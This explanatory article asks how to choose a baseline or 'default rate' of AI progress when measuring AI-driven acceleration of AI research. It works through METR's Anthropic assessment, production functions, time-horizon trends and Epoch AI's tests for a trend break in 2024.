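# Is the default rate of AI progress lower than assumed? The baseline for measuring AI-driven acceleration

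## What do "default rate" and "acceleration" mean in AI forecasting?

The default rate of AI progress is the pace at which AI systems would improve if AI gave the people who build them no significant help, while the other inputs to progress grew as they otherwise would. Forecasters and AI companies need some idea of it to judge whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. To make that judgement, they divide an observed or forecast rate of progress by a baseline rate, and the result is an acceleration multiplier. If the baseline equals the default rate for the same period, the multiplier is the speed-up that AI caused. Usually it doesn't, because nobody can observe a leading AI company working without AI, so people use some other rate as the baseline.

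A recent case shows why the baseline matters, because reports of the same result describe it differently. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the year to October 2026 with the preceding twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, and the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says the company is moving twice as quickly as "a year ago", which,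 read literally, means November 2025, just after Mowshowitz's baseline period ended. The estimate also depends on which models are included, and according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

Anthropic's safety policy uses another baseline. As Cotra summarises it, the company will treat progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is the plausible cause.

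### The inputs to progress

Training compute is the computation used to train a model that people will use. Experiment compute is the computation researchers use to test ideas, most of which never reach a finished model. Research labour is the work of thinking up those ideas, coding them and interpreting the results. Data covers the text a model learns from and, increasingly, the tasks it practises by trial and error.

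Forecasters often call all AI progress that doesn't come from extra training compute "software progress". Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) does this, and assumes that recent AI progress came half from software and half from compute.

Data is hard to classify as software progress, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) explains why. Better code for filtering web pages is like any other algorithmic improvement. Buying data, or paying people to build practice tasks by hand, is more like buying computers, because a company can keep accumulating data and tasks by spending money, and they can't be reduced to a few ideas or a small amount of code. A forecaster who counts all data improvements as software progress will mistake a bigger data budget for faster research.

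The standard way to connect research inputs with software progress is a production function. In its plainest form:

rate of software progress = k × L^a × E^(1−a)

Here L is research labour, E is experiment compute, k is a constant, and a is a number between 0 and 1 for how much labour matters relative to experiments. Doubling labour with experiment compute unchanged multiplies the rate by 2^a, which doubles it at a = 1 and leaves it unchanged at a = 0. At a = 0.5, Forethought's median assumption, the rate rises by about 41%, so a lab would need four times the labour to go twice as fast. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. It assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing experiments. With a = 0.5, a lab that lost 99% of its experiment compute could keep the same rate with a hundred times the labour, which is hard to believe.

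Forethought adds two corrections. The first is that people who work in parallel get in one another's way, so in its model thirty times as many researchers would raise the pace only 2.8-fold, while the original researchers thinking thirty times as fast would raise it 5.5-fold. The second is that improvements get harder to find as software gets better, so progress would slow if labour and experiment compute stayed constant. Years of hiring and hardware purchases supported the steady historical pace, and a default rate that continues that pace assumes that both will continue.

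The function also explains why people can quote multipliers as different as 2 and 9 for the same events. Cotra uses it to work backwards from the METR result. Training compute is one factor in overall progress, so if it grows no faster than before, software progress must more than double for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates that software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, the labour uplift (how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it) is the square of that, or 4 to 9.

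Code output is an even less direct measure of acceleration. In a July note on researcher uplift, METR (2026) starts from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors produce, relative to 2021–2024. To estimate uplift from this, METR has to account for the share of working time that coding took before AI and how well extra code can substitute for other parts of the job.

### The units

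Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have given the same performance without algorithmic improvements. A model trained with algorithms three times as efficient therefore counts as having three times its actual compute budget. Because efficiency gains multiply, progress that is "twice as fast" means squaring the annual growth factor rather than doubling it. If effective compute normally grows 16-fold a year, it would grow 256-fold a year at twice the pace.

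The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, summarises many benchmarks in one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model gets a capability number, and each benchmark gets a difficulty number and a slope. A model's predicted score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the gap between capability and difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. The paper fits all these numbers together to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. AECI, the measure that METR reported for Anthropic, is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

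The zero point and unit size of this scale are arbitrary, but they don't affect a multiplier, which is one slope divided by another. The shape of the curve can affect it, because a different shape would stretch some parts of the scale relative to others. A claim that progress on the index has doubled therefore depends partly on that modelling choice.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The time horizon grows exponentially, so people describe its pace by its doubling time. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, growth has accelerated by a factor of 1.75.

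These units are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that the index tracks the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, and that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 0.19 index units. Within families of Meta's Llama models that share a training recipe, the index also rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, by about 0.39 units for each tenfold increase. Together, the two fits imply that the horizon doubles each time effective compute roughly triples, though the Llama families differ enough that the true factor could be anywhere from 2.6 to nearly 5. Whatever the exact factor, if the relationships are linear, a given acceleration should be about the same size in each unit, so a disagreement between two multipliers more likely comes from the baselines.

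### Five candidate baselines

| Baseline | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|
| Historical average over a chosen period | Yes, after choosing the years, the companies and the unit |
| Human researchers with no AI help | No, it is counterfactual |
| AI frozen at an earlier generation | Not for a whole company, though small trials could compare researchers using old and new models |
| Compute held constant | No, though statistical models of past data give estimates |
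| Compute growing as projected | The compute growth, yes, in time; the progress it would have brought without AI help, no |

Strictly defined, the default rate is the rate of AI progress with no significant help from AI and with compute growing as it otherwise would. It combines two of these rows, and no measurement gives it directly.

Historical averages are popular baselines because the data exist, but there is no standard choice of years. Forethought measures speed-ups against 2020–2024. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" about a more than threefold acceleration, which it described as the past three years' progress happening every year. Epoch AI tested for acceleration against a straight line through data from 2023 onward. Frontier progress on the ECI sped up during 2024, so an earlier start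 year tends to give a lower baseline and a larger multiplier.

Measured acceleration also depends on which company's history is used as the baseline. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread opened in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to the METR report by separating the companies. On this reading, the industry's 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's own slope doubled only in late 2025. Anthropic is therefore now moving about twice as fast as it used to, but only somewhat faster than OpenAI has moved since 2024. Both comparisons use real data but measure different things, and neither removes the effect of any help AI was already giving in the baseline years.

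A world in which humans get no AI help at all is hard to define, because AI models now generate training data for their successors and grade their successors' answers. Without this, the current way of training reasoning models might not work at all. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, therefore allows AIs a "static role" in its without-AI condition. A model may produce synthetic data or serve as the subject of an experiment, but it may not improve the training process, choose experiments or carry them out.

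They also assume that this imaginary laboratory has a human workforce projected from historical growth at OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company, and they use the same workforce for every real company. If they used each company's actual staff instead, a company that dismissed the researchers its AI had made redundant would see its multiplier rise sharply, even though the AI had not changed. But with a projected workforce, the multiplier doesn't measure how much faster a particular company's present staff are working.

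The summary table in Kokotajlo and Lifland labels their AI R&D progress multiplier as a comparison with "humans-only" progress, but their fuller definition uses a baseline with AI frozen at an earlier generation. The multiplier is the number of weeks of work with "no post-2024 AIs speeding up algorithmic progress" that would equal one week with such AIs. The freeze date varied within the project. A late-2024 survey of four researchers at leading companies used a baseline of no post-2022 AIs and got a median of 1.15. The AI 2027 website, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland had in mind a cut-off of no post-2023 AIs, showed 1.05 for December 2024. The different cut-offs account for some of the gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland also thought the survey answers were too high, because people tend to forget how much smaller the gain in progress is than the gain in labour.

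A practical reason to choose a recent freeze date is that people find it easier to imagine losing the newest tools than to remember working without any. But a reader who sees "1.05x" on a website will probably take it to mean "compared with no AI". If the older models helped at all, the speed-up compared with no AI is larger than 1.05x.

Holding compute constant lowers the baseline a good deal. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models gained about 0.55 index units a year overall, and would have gained about 0.3 (uncertainty range 0.1 to 0.5) from software alone if training compute had stayed fixed. Forethought simulates a future with fixed compute but reports the results in years of ordinary progress, which include compute growth. It attributes half of ordinary progress to software, so its "three years of progress in one year" equals six years of software progress. A reader could fairly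 call this a threefold or a sixfold acceleration, depending on the baseline.

"Constant compute" is also usually defined too loosely. The multiplier in Kokotajlo and Lifland limits growth in the largest training run to about 1%, while the laboratory's total compute supply and workforce continue on trend. Their separate forecast of how long humans alone would take to get from one AI milestone to the next also holds the hardware supply and the number of researchers constant. Progress is much slower under those assumptions because nothing offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

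The remaining baseline assumes that compute grows at the rate a forecaster expects. Redwood Research cites a historical trend of 4.5-fold growth a year in frontier training compute and projects about 3.5-fold, with spending rising 2.6-fold and hardware delivering 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. If software progress contributes another 4.5-fold a year, which is Redwood's rough guess, effective compute would grow about 16-fold a year on the projection and 20-fold on the old trend. Progress is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the projected pace is only 8% slower.

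If a company's effective compute grew 250-fold in a year, its multiplier would be 2.0 against the projection, 1.8 against the old trend and 3.7 against constant training compute. The last figure is unfair because the company's total still includes a year of hardware growth. Removing 3.5-fold compute growth from that total as well lowers the multiplier to 2.8, which is within the range Cotra gives for software progress when overall progress doubles.

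## What changes if the default rate is lower than assumed?

If the default rate is lower than assumed, AI caused more of the measured improvement in AI than estimated. Forecast dates that assume AI will make research three times as fast would be too early, because the forecasts multiply a default rate that is too high.

Both results follow from one equation. Take a year of progress at the old pace as the unit, so that the old pace is 1.0 by definition. Then

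observed rate = default rate × AI-caused speed-up

When the overall rate of progress has been measured, a lower default rate implies a larger speed-up from AI. Forecasts often start from the speed-up instead, in which case a lower default rate reduces the predicted rate of progress.

### A measured rate

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and Mowshowitz reports that the figure is closer to 1.9. If the default is still 1.0, the AI-caused speed-up is also 1.9. With a default of 0.7 it is 2.7, and with a default of 1.3 it is about 1.5. Lowering the default by 0.3 therefore adds 0.8 to the speed-up, while raising it by 0.3 subtracts only 0.4. Someone who thought 0.7 and 1.3 equally likely should expect an average speed-up of about 2.1, slightly more than the 1.9 implied by a default of 1.0.

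A default above 1.0 is plausible because the pace of progress has jumped before without much help from AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and growth on METR's time horizon benchmark sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were still too weak then to explain the change, nostalgebraist argues, and Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 could be a later instance of the same gain from reasoning training. If so, Anthropic would have sped up even without AI's help, and dividing its new pace by its old one overstates AI's contribution.

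The observed rate is uncertain too. Lorica notes that METR's figure runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. That range becomes 1.6 to 4.1 with a default of 0.7, and 0.85 to 2.2 with a default of 1.3. A value below 1 would mean that AI was slowing the company down, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence, so the lowest measured rates and the highest defaults probably aren't both correct.

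### A date forecast from an assumed multiplier

Suppose a milestone is 4 units away, where one unit is a year of progress at the old pace, and a forecaster expects AI to triple the default rate. If the default rate is 1.0 units a year, progress runs at 3 units a year and the milestone takes 1.3 years. If the default rate is 0.6, progress runs at 1.8 units a year and the milestone takes 2.2 years.

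Multiplying a threefold speed-up by the default rate only works if the speed-up is relative to the default. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which the threefold acceleration was relative to past progress. That figure is already a forecast of the total rate, 3 units a year, so multiplying it by a default of 0.6 would be a mistake. The AI 2027 multiplier, however, does need to be multiplied by a default.

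The two calculations are also easy to mix up. Someone who assumes a default of 0.7 will read the Anthropic measurement as a 2.7-fold speed-up. If they then multiply the old pace by 2.7, they get 2.7 units a year and put the milestone 1.5 years away. But Anthropic is moving at 1.9 units a year, so the milestone is 2.1 years away under any default, as long as nothing else changes.

The default matters to a forecast when conditions change. Suppose the AI-caused speed-up grows next year by the same factor as last year. With a constant default of 1.0, the rate would go from 1.9 to 3.6. If the default dropped to 0.7 once and then stayed there, the rate would reach 5.2, because the past year's AI gain was larger than it looked and no further drop in the default would offset next year's gain. If the default kept falling by 30% a year, the rate would again reach 3.6. A forecaster who argues for a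 low default therefore has to say whether it will keep falling.

The 4 units are often the least reliable number in the calculation. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) measures AI's gains in research judgement per "year of progress at the 2025 pace". Part of that judgement is knowing whether a gain on a test will carry over to something of real value. If this skill improves by half a standard deviation per unit, the model gives February 2029 as the date for AI that outperforms top human experts. If it improves by three standard deviations per unit, the date is June 2027. This 20-month gap comes from the assumption about how much the skill improves per unit of progress, and it is larger than the 11 months that the lower default added in the example above.

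### Acceleration that doesn't show in the trend

If the default rate falls from 1.0 to 0.6 while AI makes progress 1.67 times as fast, the observed rate stays at 1.0. A chart of progress would show a straight line, and someone looking only at the chart would conclude that AI isn't helping.

This could happen gradually. If the hiring or hardware growth behind the old pace slowed, AI labour could fill the gap for a while. Suppose the default rate fell from 1.0 to 0.8 to 0.6 over two years while the AI-caused speed-up rose from 1.0 to 1.25 to 1.67. The observed rate would stay at 1.0, so progress would look steady. If the default rate then held at 0.6 for a year while the AI-caused speed-up grew by another third, the observed rate would jump to 1.33. People would date the start of the acceleration to that third year, although the AI-caused speed-up had also grown by a third the year before.

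Critics often object that forecasters who extend a historical trend and then add a speed-up from AI are double counting, because the trend already includes AI's help. This problem grows with the amount of hidden acceleration. The double counting is trivial if AI made research 3% faster in the years the trend covers. But if AI made research 67% faster, extending the trend assumes that AI will keep offsetting a falling default rate, and the forecast should rise only if AI's help grows by more than that offset requires.

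Finding a hidden speed-up requires evidence other than the trend, such as METR's July note. In it, Thomas Kwa concludes that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output implies a researcher uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, in every economic model he tried. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Still, an uplift of 2 can illustrate the calculation. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, it makes software progress 1.4 times as fast. If software is also half of all progress, overall progress becomes about 1.2 times as fast. If the overall rate of progress nevertheless stayed the same, the default rate would have dropped to about 0.83 times its earlier level.

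### How AI can explain more than 100% of the change

If progress used to run at 1.0 units a year, would now run at 0.7 without AI, and is observed at 1.9, then AI contributes 1.2 units a year. That is 133% of the visible increase of 0.9. The share exceeds 100% because AI also makes up for the 0.3-unit fall in the default rate, just as a firm that loses three employees has to hire twelve to end up with nine more than before.

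METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's estimates that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. One can get the same number by adding 80% of the increase in pace, from 1.0 to 1.9, to the old pace, which gives 1.72. But if other causes supplied the remaining 20%, the pace without AI would now be 1.18 rather than 1.0, and the AI-caused speed-up would be 1.9 divided by 1.18, or about 1.6.

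Read this way, the 80% figure implies that the default has risen, which seems to contradict a default of 0.7. Both figures can hold if the 80% is AI's share of the total increase from favourable changes, before subtracting any slowdown. Suppose AI added 1.2 units, other favourable changes added 0.3, and slower growth in some inputs removed 0.6. AI then supplied 80% of the increase, and the default is still 0.7. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, as Cotra points out, so outsiders can't easily tell which kind of share METR meant.

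Another difficulty is how to count inputs that grew *because of* AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share to below 50%. On the arithmetic used here, a 50% share means a default of 1.45 and an AI-caused speed-up of 1.3. But if Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, it wouldn't have added that compute without AI, and the default would be lower than 1.45. Tadepalli's accounting makes sense for deciding whether to regulate compute, but much less sense for estimating how fast the company would have moved without AI.

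AI's percentage share also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, which suits effects that multiply, it rises from 133% to 156%. It is safer to report the default rate and the speed-up without the share.

### A wrong past or a falling default

Two people can agree that the default is 0.7 and mean quite different things by it. One thinks the old pace was never 1.0, perhaps because somebody chose unusual years or because the index exaggerated progress in those years. The other thinks 1.0 was correct at the time, but that progress without AI would since have slowed to 0.7. They agree on the AI-caused speed-up and on little else:

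| | Past pace overstated | Past pace correct, default has fallen |
|---|---|---|
| True pace in the baseline years | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Default now | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Observed rate now | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Visible acceleration | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| AI-caused speed-up | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| AI's share of the visible change | 100% | 133% |

Old benchmark results can show that someone overstated the past rate of progress, but not that the default rate has fallen since. Showing that requires evidence about what has happened to compute, staffing and the supply of ideas.

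*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes an argument of this second kind. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the default would fall from 1.0 to 0.5. This requires software progress to slow down along with compute. If software supplied half of progress and kept its pace, the default would fall only to 0.75. The paper tests the theoretical model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and finds that time horizons rise with training compute along about the same line in both. That supports the link between training compute and capability, but a comparison of models within a family is little evidence of whether researchers with less compute would find fewer improvements.

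*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's benchmark data, estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable part of compute spending and can no longer expand so quickly. On a logarithmic scale, threefold growth is 48% of tenfold growth. If the pace without AI fell back to threefold, AI could double it, to ninefold a year, and the trend would still be slightly below the recent one. The tenfold figure would then overstate the default rate, even though it measured past growth accurately.

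Doubts about the index often matter less than people expect, because the ratio between the two periods changes only if the index distorts them by different proportions. If it exaggerates progress by 50% in both periods, true rates of 1.0 and 1.9 appear as 1.5 and 2.85, and the ratio is still 1.9. If it exaggerates only the recent period, by 20%, a true ratio of 1.6 appears as about 1.9.

However, "equally" has to mean in equal proportion. Suppose companies' training towards the benchmarks adds 0.3 units a year to measured progress in both periods. The true rates are then 0.7 and 1.6 rather than 1.0 and 1.9, so the constant bias hides some of the acceleration, which is really a factor of 2.3 rather than 1.9.

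Release schedules can create a bias that grows over time. When companies release models more often, the record score rises in more frequent steps, which can look like faster progress even if nothing else has changed. In one version of its analysis, Epoch AI guards against this by drawing a line between successive record-setting models rather than holding the score flat until the next release.

### Does AI multiply progress or add to it?

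The forecast example assumed that AI multiplies the progress that would have happened anyway. That assumption fits if AI makes every researcher faster at their usual work. But AI could also do separate research, such as searching for faster code, and add a roughly fixed amount of progress each year.

Suppose a forecaster estimates AI's effect when the default rate of progress is 1.0 units per year and the total rate is 1.9. The default rate then drops to 0.7. If AI multiplies the default rate, the new total is 0.7 × 1.9, or 1.33. If AI adds a fixed amount to the default rate, the new total is 0.7 + 0.9, or 1.6. A milestone 4 units away would take 3 years in the first case and 2.5 years in the second.

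Most models of AI research contain a bit of both. On a logarithmic scale, training compute and software progress add together, while faster research labour multiplies only the software part. Suppose each supplied 0.5 of the old pace. To bring the total to 1.9, AI must make software progress 2.8 times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9. Now take 0.3 off the default:

- If growth in training compute accounts for the whole loss, the total is 0.2 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.6, as if AI's effect were additive.
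- If both parts shrink in proportion, the total is 0.35 + 0.35 × 2.8 = 1.33, as if it were multiplicative.
- If software accounts for the whole loss, the total is 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 1.06, which is worse than either.

So the reason for a fall in the default rate can matter as much as its size. A chip shortage would probably reduce both training runs and experiments, so 1.6 looks optimistic in that case. If researchers were running out of good ideas, the third result would be more accurate, and AI that made them 2.8 times as fast would only just restore the old pace of progress.

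### Bounds on a rate nobody can observe

A sceptic could say that all this is arithmetic on an invented number, since nobody can check whether Anthropic's default is 0.7 or 1.3.

Measuring progress while the company banned AI for a month would probably underestimate the default rate. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, as Cotra notes, so researchers who lost their AI tools today would face harder problems than researchers who had never had them. They would also be out of practice at working without AI. The result would still be useful as a lower bound on the default rate and an upper bound on the AI-caused speed-up.

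The default rate can be bounded without any experiment. It can't exceed the observed rate of 1.9 unless AI is slowing research down on balance. If training compute supplied half of the old pace and is still growing as before, the default is at least 0.5, even if human researchers without AI would have found no software improvements. The AI-caused speed-up then lies between 1 and 3.8. The lower limit on the default would fall if compute growth had slowed. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that Anthropic's training compute didn't grow any faster during the acceleration, but this doesn't rule out slower growth.

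One can narrow this range by asking how much faster researchers would have to work for each default to be true. The table below assumes an observed rate of 1.9, equal weight on labour and experiment compute, and no extra experiment compute from AI.

| Default | From training compute | From software | Software speed-up needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.75 | 3 |
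| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 4.4 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 49 |

A low default therefore requires researchers to be getting at least 12 times as much done, and close to 50 times as much if the shortfall is in software. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, according to Cotra, which would fit a default of 0.7 only if slower growth in training compute explained the whole drop. But self-reported productivity is weak evidence, and the experimental figures are much lower. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had to make a model-training script run faster. Those randomly assigned to use Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8. The full uplift on this task is probably larger, because the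 comparison is with an older AI system rather than with none, but a single well-defined task is weak evidence about the rest of a researcher's job.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. At a default of 1.0, the uplift needed falls from 8 to 2.8 if Anthropic expanded experiment compute in step with the labour uplift, which Tadepalli suggests it had reason to do. How much a given labour uplift speeds up progress is also disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing with its Mythos model, or about 40. Redwood Research thinks an uplift of 40 would do much more than double progress. With the equal weights in the table, an uplift of 9 would be enough to double it.

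Better records inside the companies could settle part of this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that leading AI companies track the automation of their own research in standard formats, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable. For the default rate, the most useful records would be of labour uplift, experiment compute and training compute over the same months. An analyst could use them to rule out many rows of a table like the one above, without having to observe a company that doesn't use AI.

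## How fast has AI progress been, and which years make a fair baseline?

AI progress sped up around 2024, so the recent pace looks strongly accelerated against a baseline that starts in 2019 but only slightly accelerated against one that starts in 2024. Which baseline is fairer depends mostly on whether the pace of 2024 and 2025 could have lasted without AI's help.

### The time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon has the longest public record. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. The researchers timed skilled people on two existing sets of software and research tasks, plus 66 shorter tasks of their own, and then gave the tasks to AI agents. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success (METR, *Task-Completion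 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

On the original 2025 data, the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR said then that the pace might have risen in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this estimate rested on six data points. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On those figures, progress in 2025 was 1.6 times as fast as the historical average but only 1.4 times as fast as in 2024.

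METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the recent trends became steeper. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

The table compares the November figure with each of METR's earlier trends.

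| Baseline | Doubling time | November 2026 pace relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 1.8 |
| Models since 2023, old task set | 165 days | 1.5 |
| Models since 2023, new task set | 131 days | 1.2 |
| Models since 2024, old task set | 109 days | 1.0 |
| Models since 2024, new task set | 89 days | 0.8 |

So the same measurement can support a claim that AI progress has nearly doubled in speed or that it has slowed by a fifth. The last row is weak evidence of an actual slowdown, because the November update used yet another set of tasks.

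Greenblatt's 185-day doubling time for 2024 seems inconsistent with METR's 109 days for models released since 2024. The difference is probably due to very slow progress between March 2023 and May 2024. In METR's January estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and the version OpenAI released that November had 3.6. GPT-4o reached only five or six minutes in May 2024, so the horizon had not doubled even once in fourteen months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. The horizon therefore doubled about every three months if measured from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, but about every five if measured from GPT-4. A baseline that starts in 2024 excludes most of the slow period and includes all of the faster growth that followed.

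The most recent measurements are the least certain. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a failed forecast of time horizons. The forecast started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours at the beginning of the year. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for the faster recent pace. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which allows anything from almost no progress to nearly four doublings. A noisy estimate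 for one model has little effect on a trend through several years of data, but a large effect on an estimate of whether progress sped up in the past few months, which is usually what people want to know.

For the November update, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI is improving at choosing what to research.

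### Did the trend break in 2024?

A bend in a chart can be noise, and trying enough starting dates can produce a faster recent trend. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for a real change in trend by comparing how well different curves predicted results that weren't used to fit them. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

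Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a single straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models. Epoch AI tested each curve by using the data available up to some date to predict the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. A curve that bends only to fit earlier points tends to predict poorly.

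The pair of lines fit best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models had. But several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate.

That remaining uncertainty affects the choice of baseline. If progress switched once from one steady pace to another, a forecaster must decide which of the two would have continued. If progress has been speeding up all along, no average of past years is a fair estimate of today's default, because the default was already rising before AI gave much help.

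The label "reasoning models" also covers several developments that arrived within months of one another. Developers used much more reinforcement learning, models began writing out intermediate steps, and companies let them use more computation for each answer. Epoch AI's test dates the change but does not identify which of these developments caused it.

WeirdML V2 was the one benchmark whose results a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers haven't trained models for the benchmark's conditions, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Alternatively, there may have been a break that is hard to detect, since the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

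If the first explanation is right, the speed-up of 2024 was largely confined to work like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and a model can learn by trial and error. All three measures that accelerated rely heavily on such work, so they could be fairly accurate for coding and still overstate progress in AI as a whole.

### Could the fast years happen only once?

The main argument for a lower default starts from how little extra compute it took to expand reinforcement learning at first. If a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, using ten times as much adds only 9% to the total. Once reinforcement learning takes half of the training compute, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. A company can make the first increase at any time, but it soon runs out of chips for increases like the second.

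*METR Time Horizons* calculates the effect of such a gain. If models' horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, instead of every seven, they end up about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, which is equivalent to skipping ahead two years. Progress then returns to its old pace from a higher starting point, so a baseline drawn from the two fast years would be twice the lasting rate. The same applies if the main cause was letting models compute for longer on each answer, an explanation the analysis credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, because that also gets expensive once models do a lot of it.

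The 2025 results give this some support. On METR's January estimates, the horizon rose from 121 minutes with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 in November, doubling about every five months rather than every 3.5 months as in the trend. A reader commenting on the analysis saw the same pattern more clearly in the horizon at 80% reliability, which seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, climb quickly as reinforcement learning grew, and return to its earlier slope after o3. Opus 4.6 didn't clearly break from the trend in either direction. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, it was slightly above the trend line at 50% reliability, well within the margin of error, and on the line or slightly below it at 80%.

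Before 2025, Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a big expansion of reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour time horizons by about August. The expansion happened, and so did several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but there were no very large jumps. This could mean that reinforcement learning is weaker than people thought, in which case progress would also slow less when that expansion slows. If the doubling time for time horizons returned from 2025's 135 days to the historical 210, the pace would fall by about a third.

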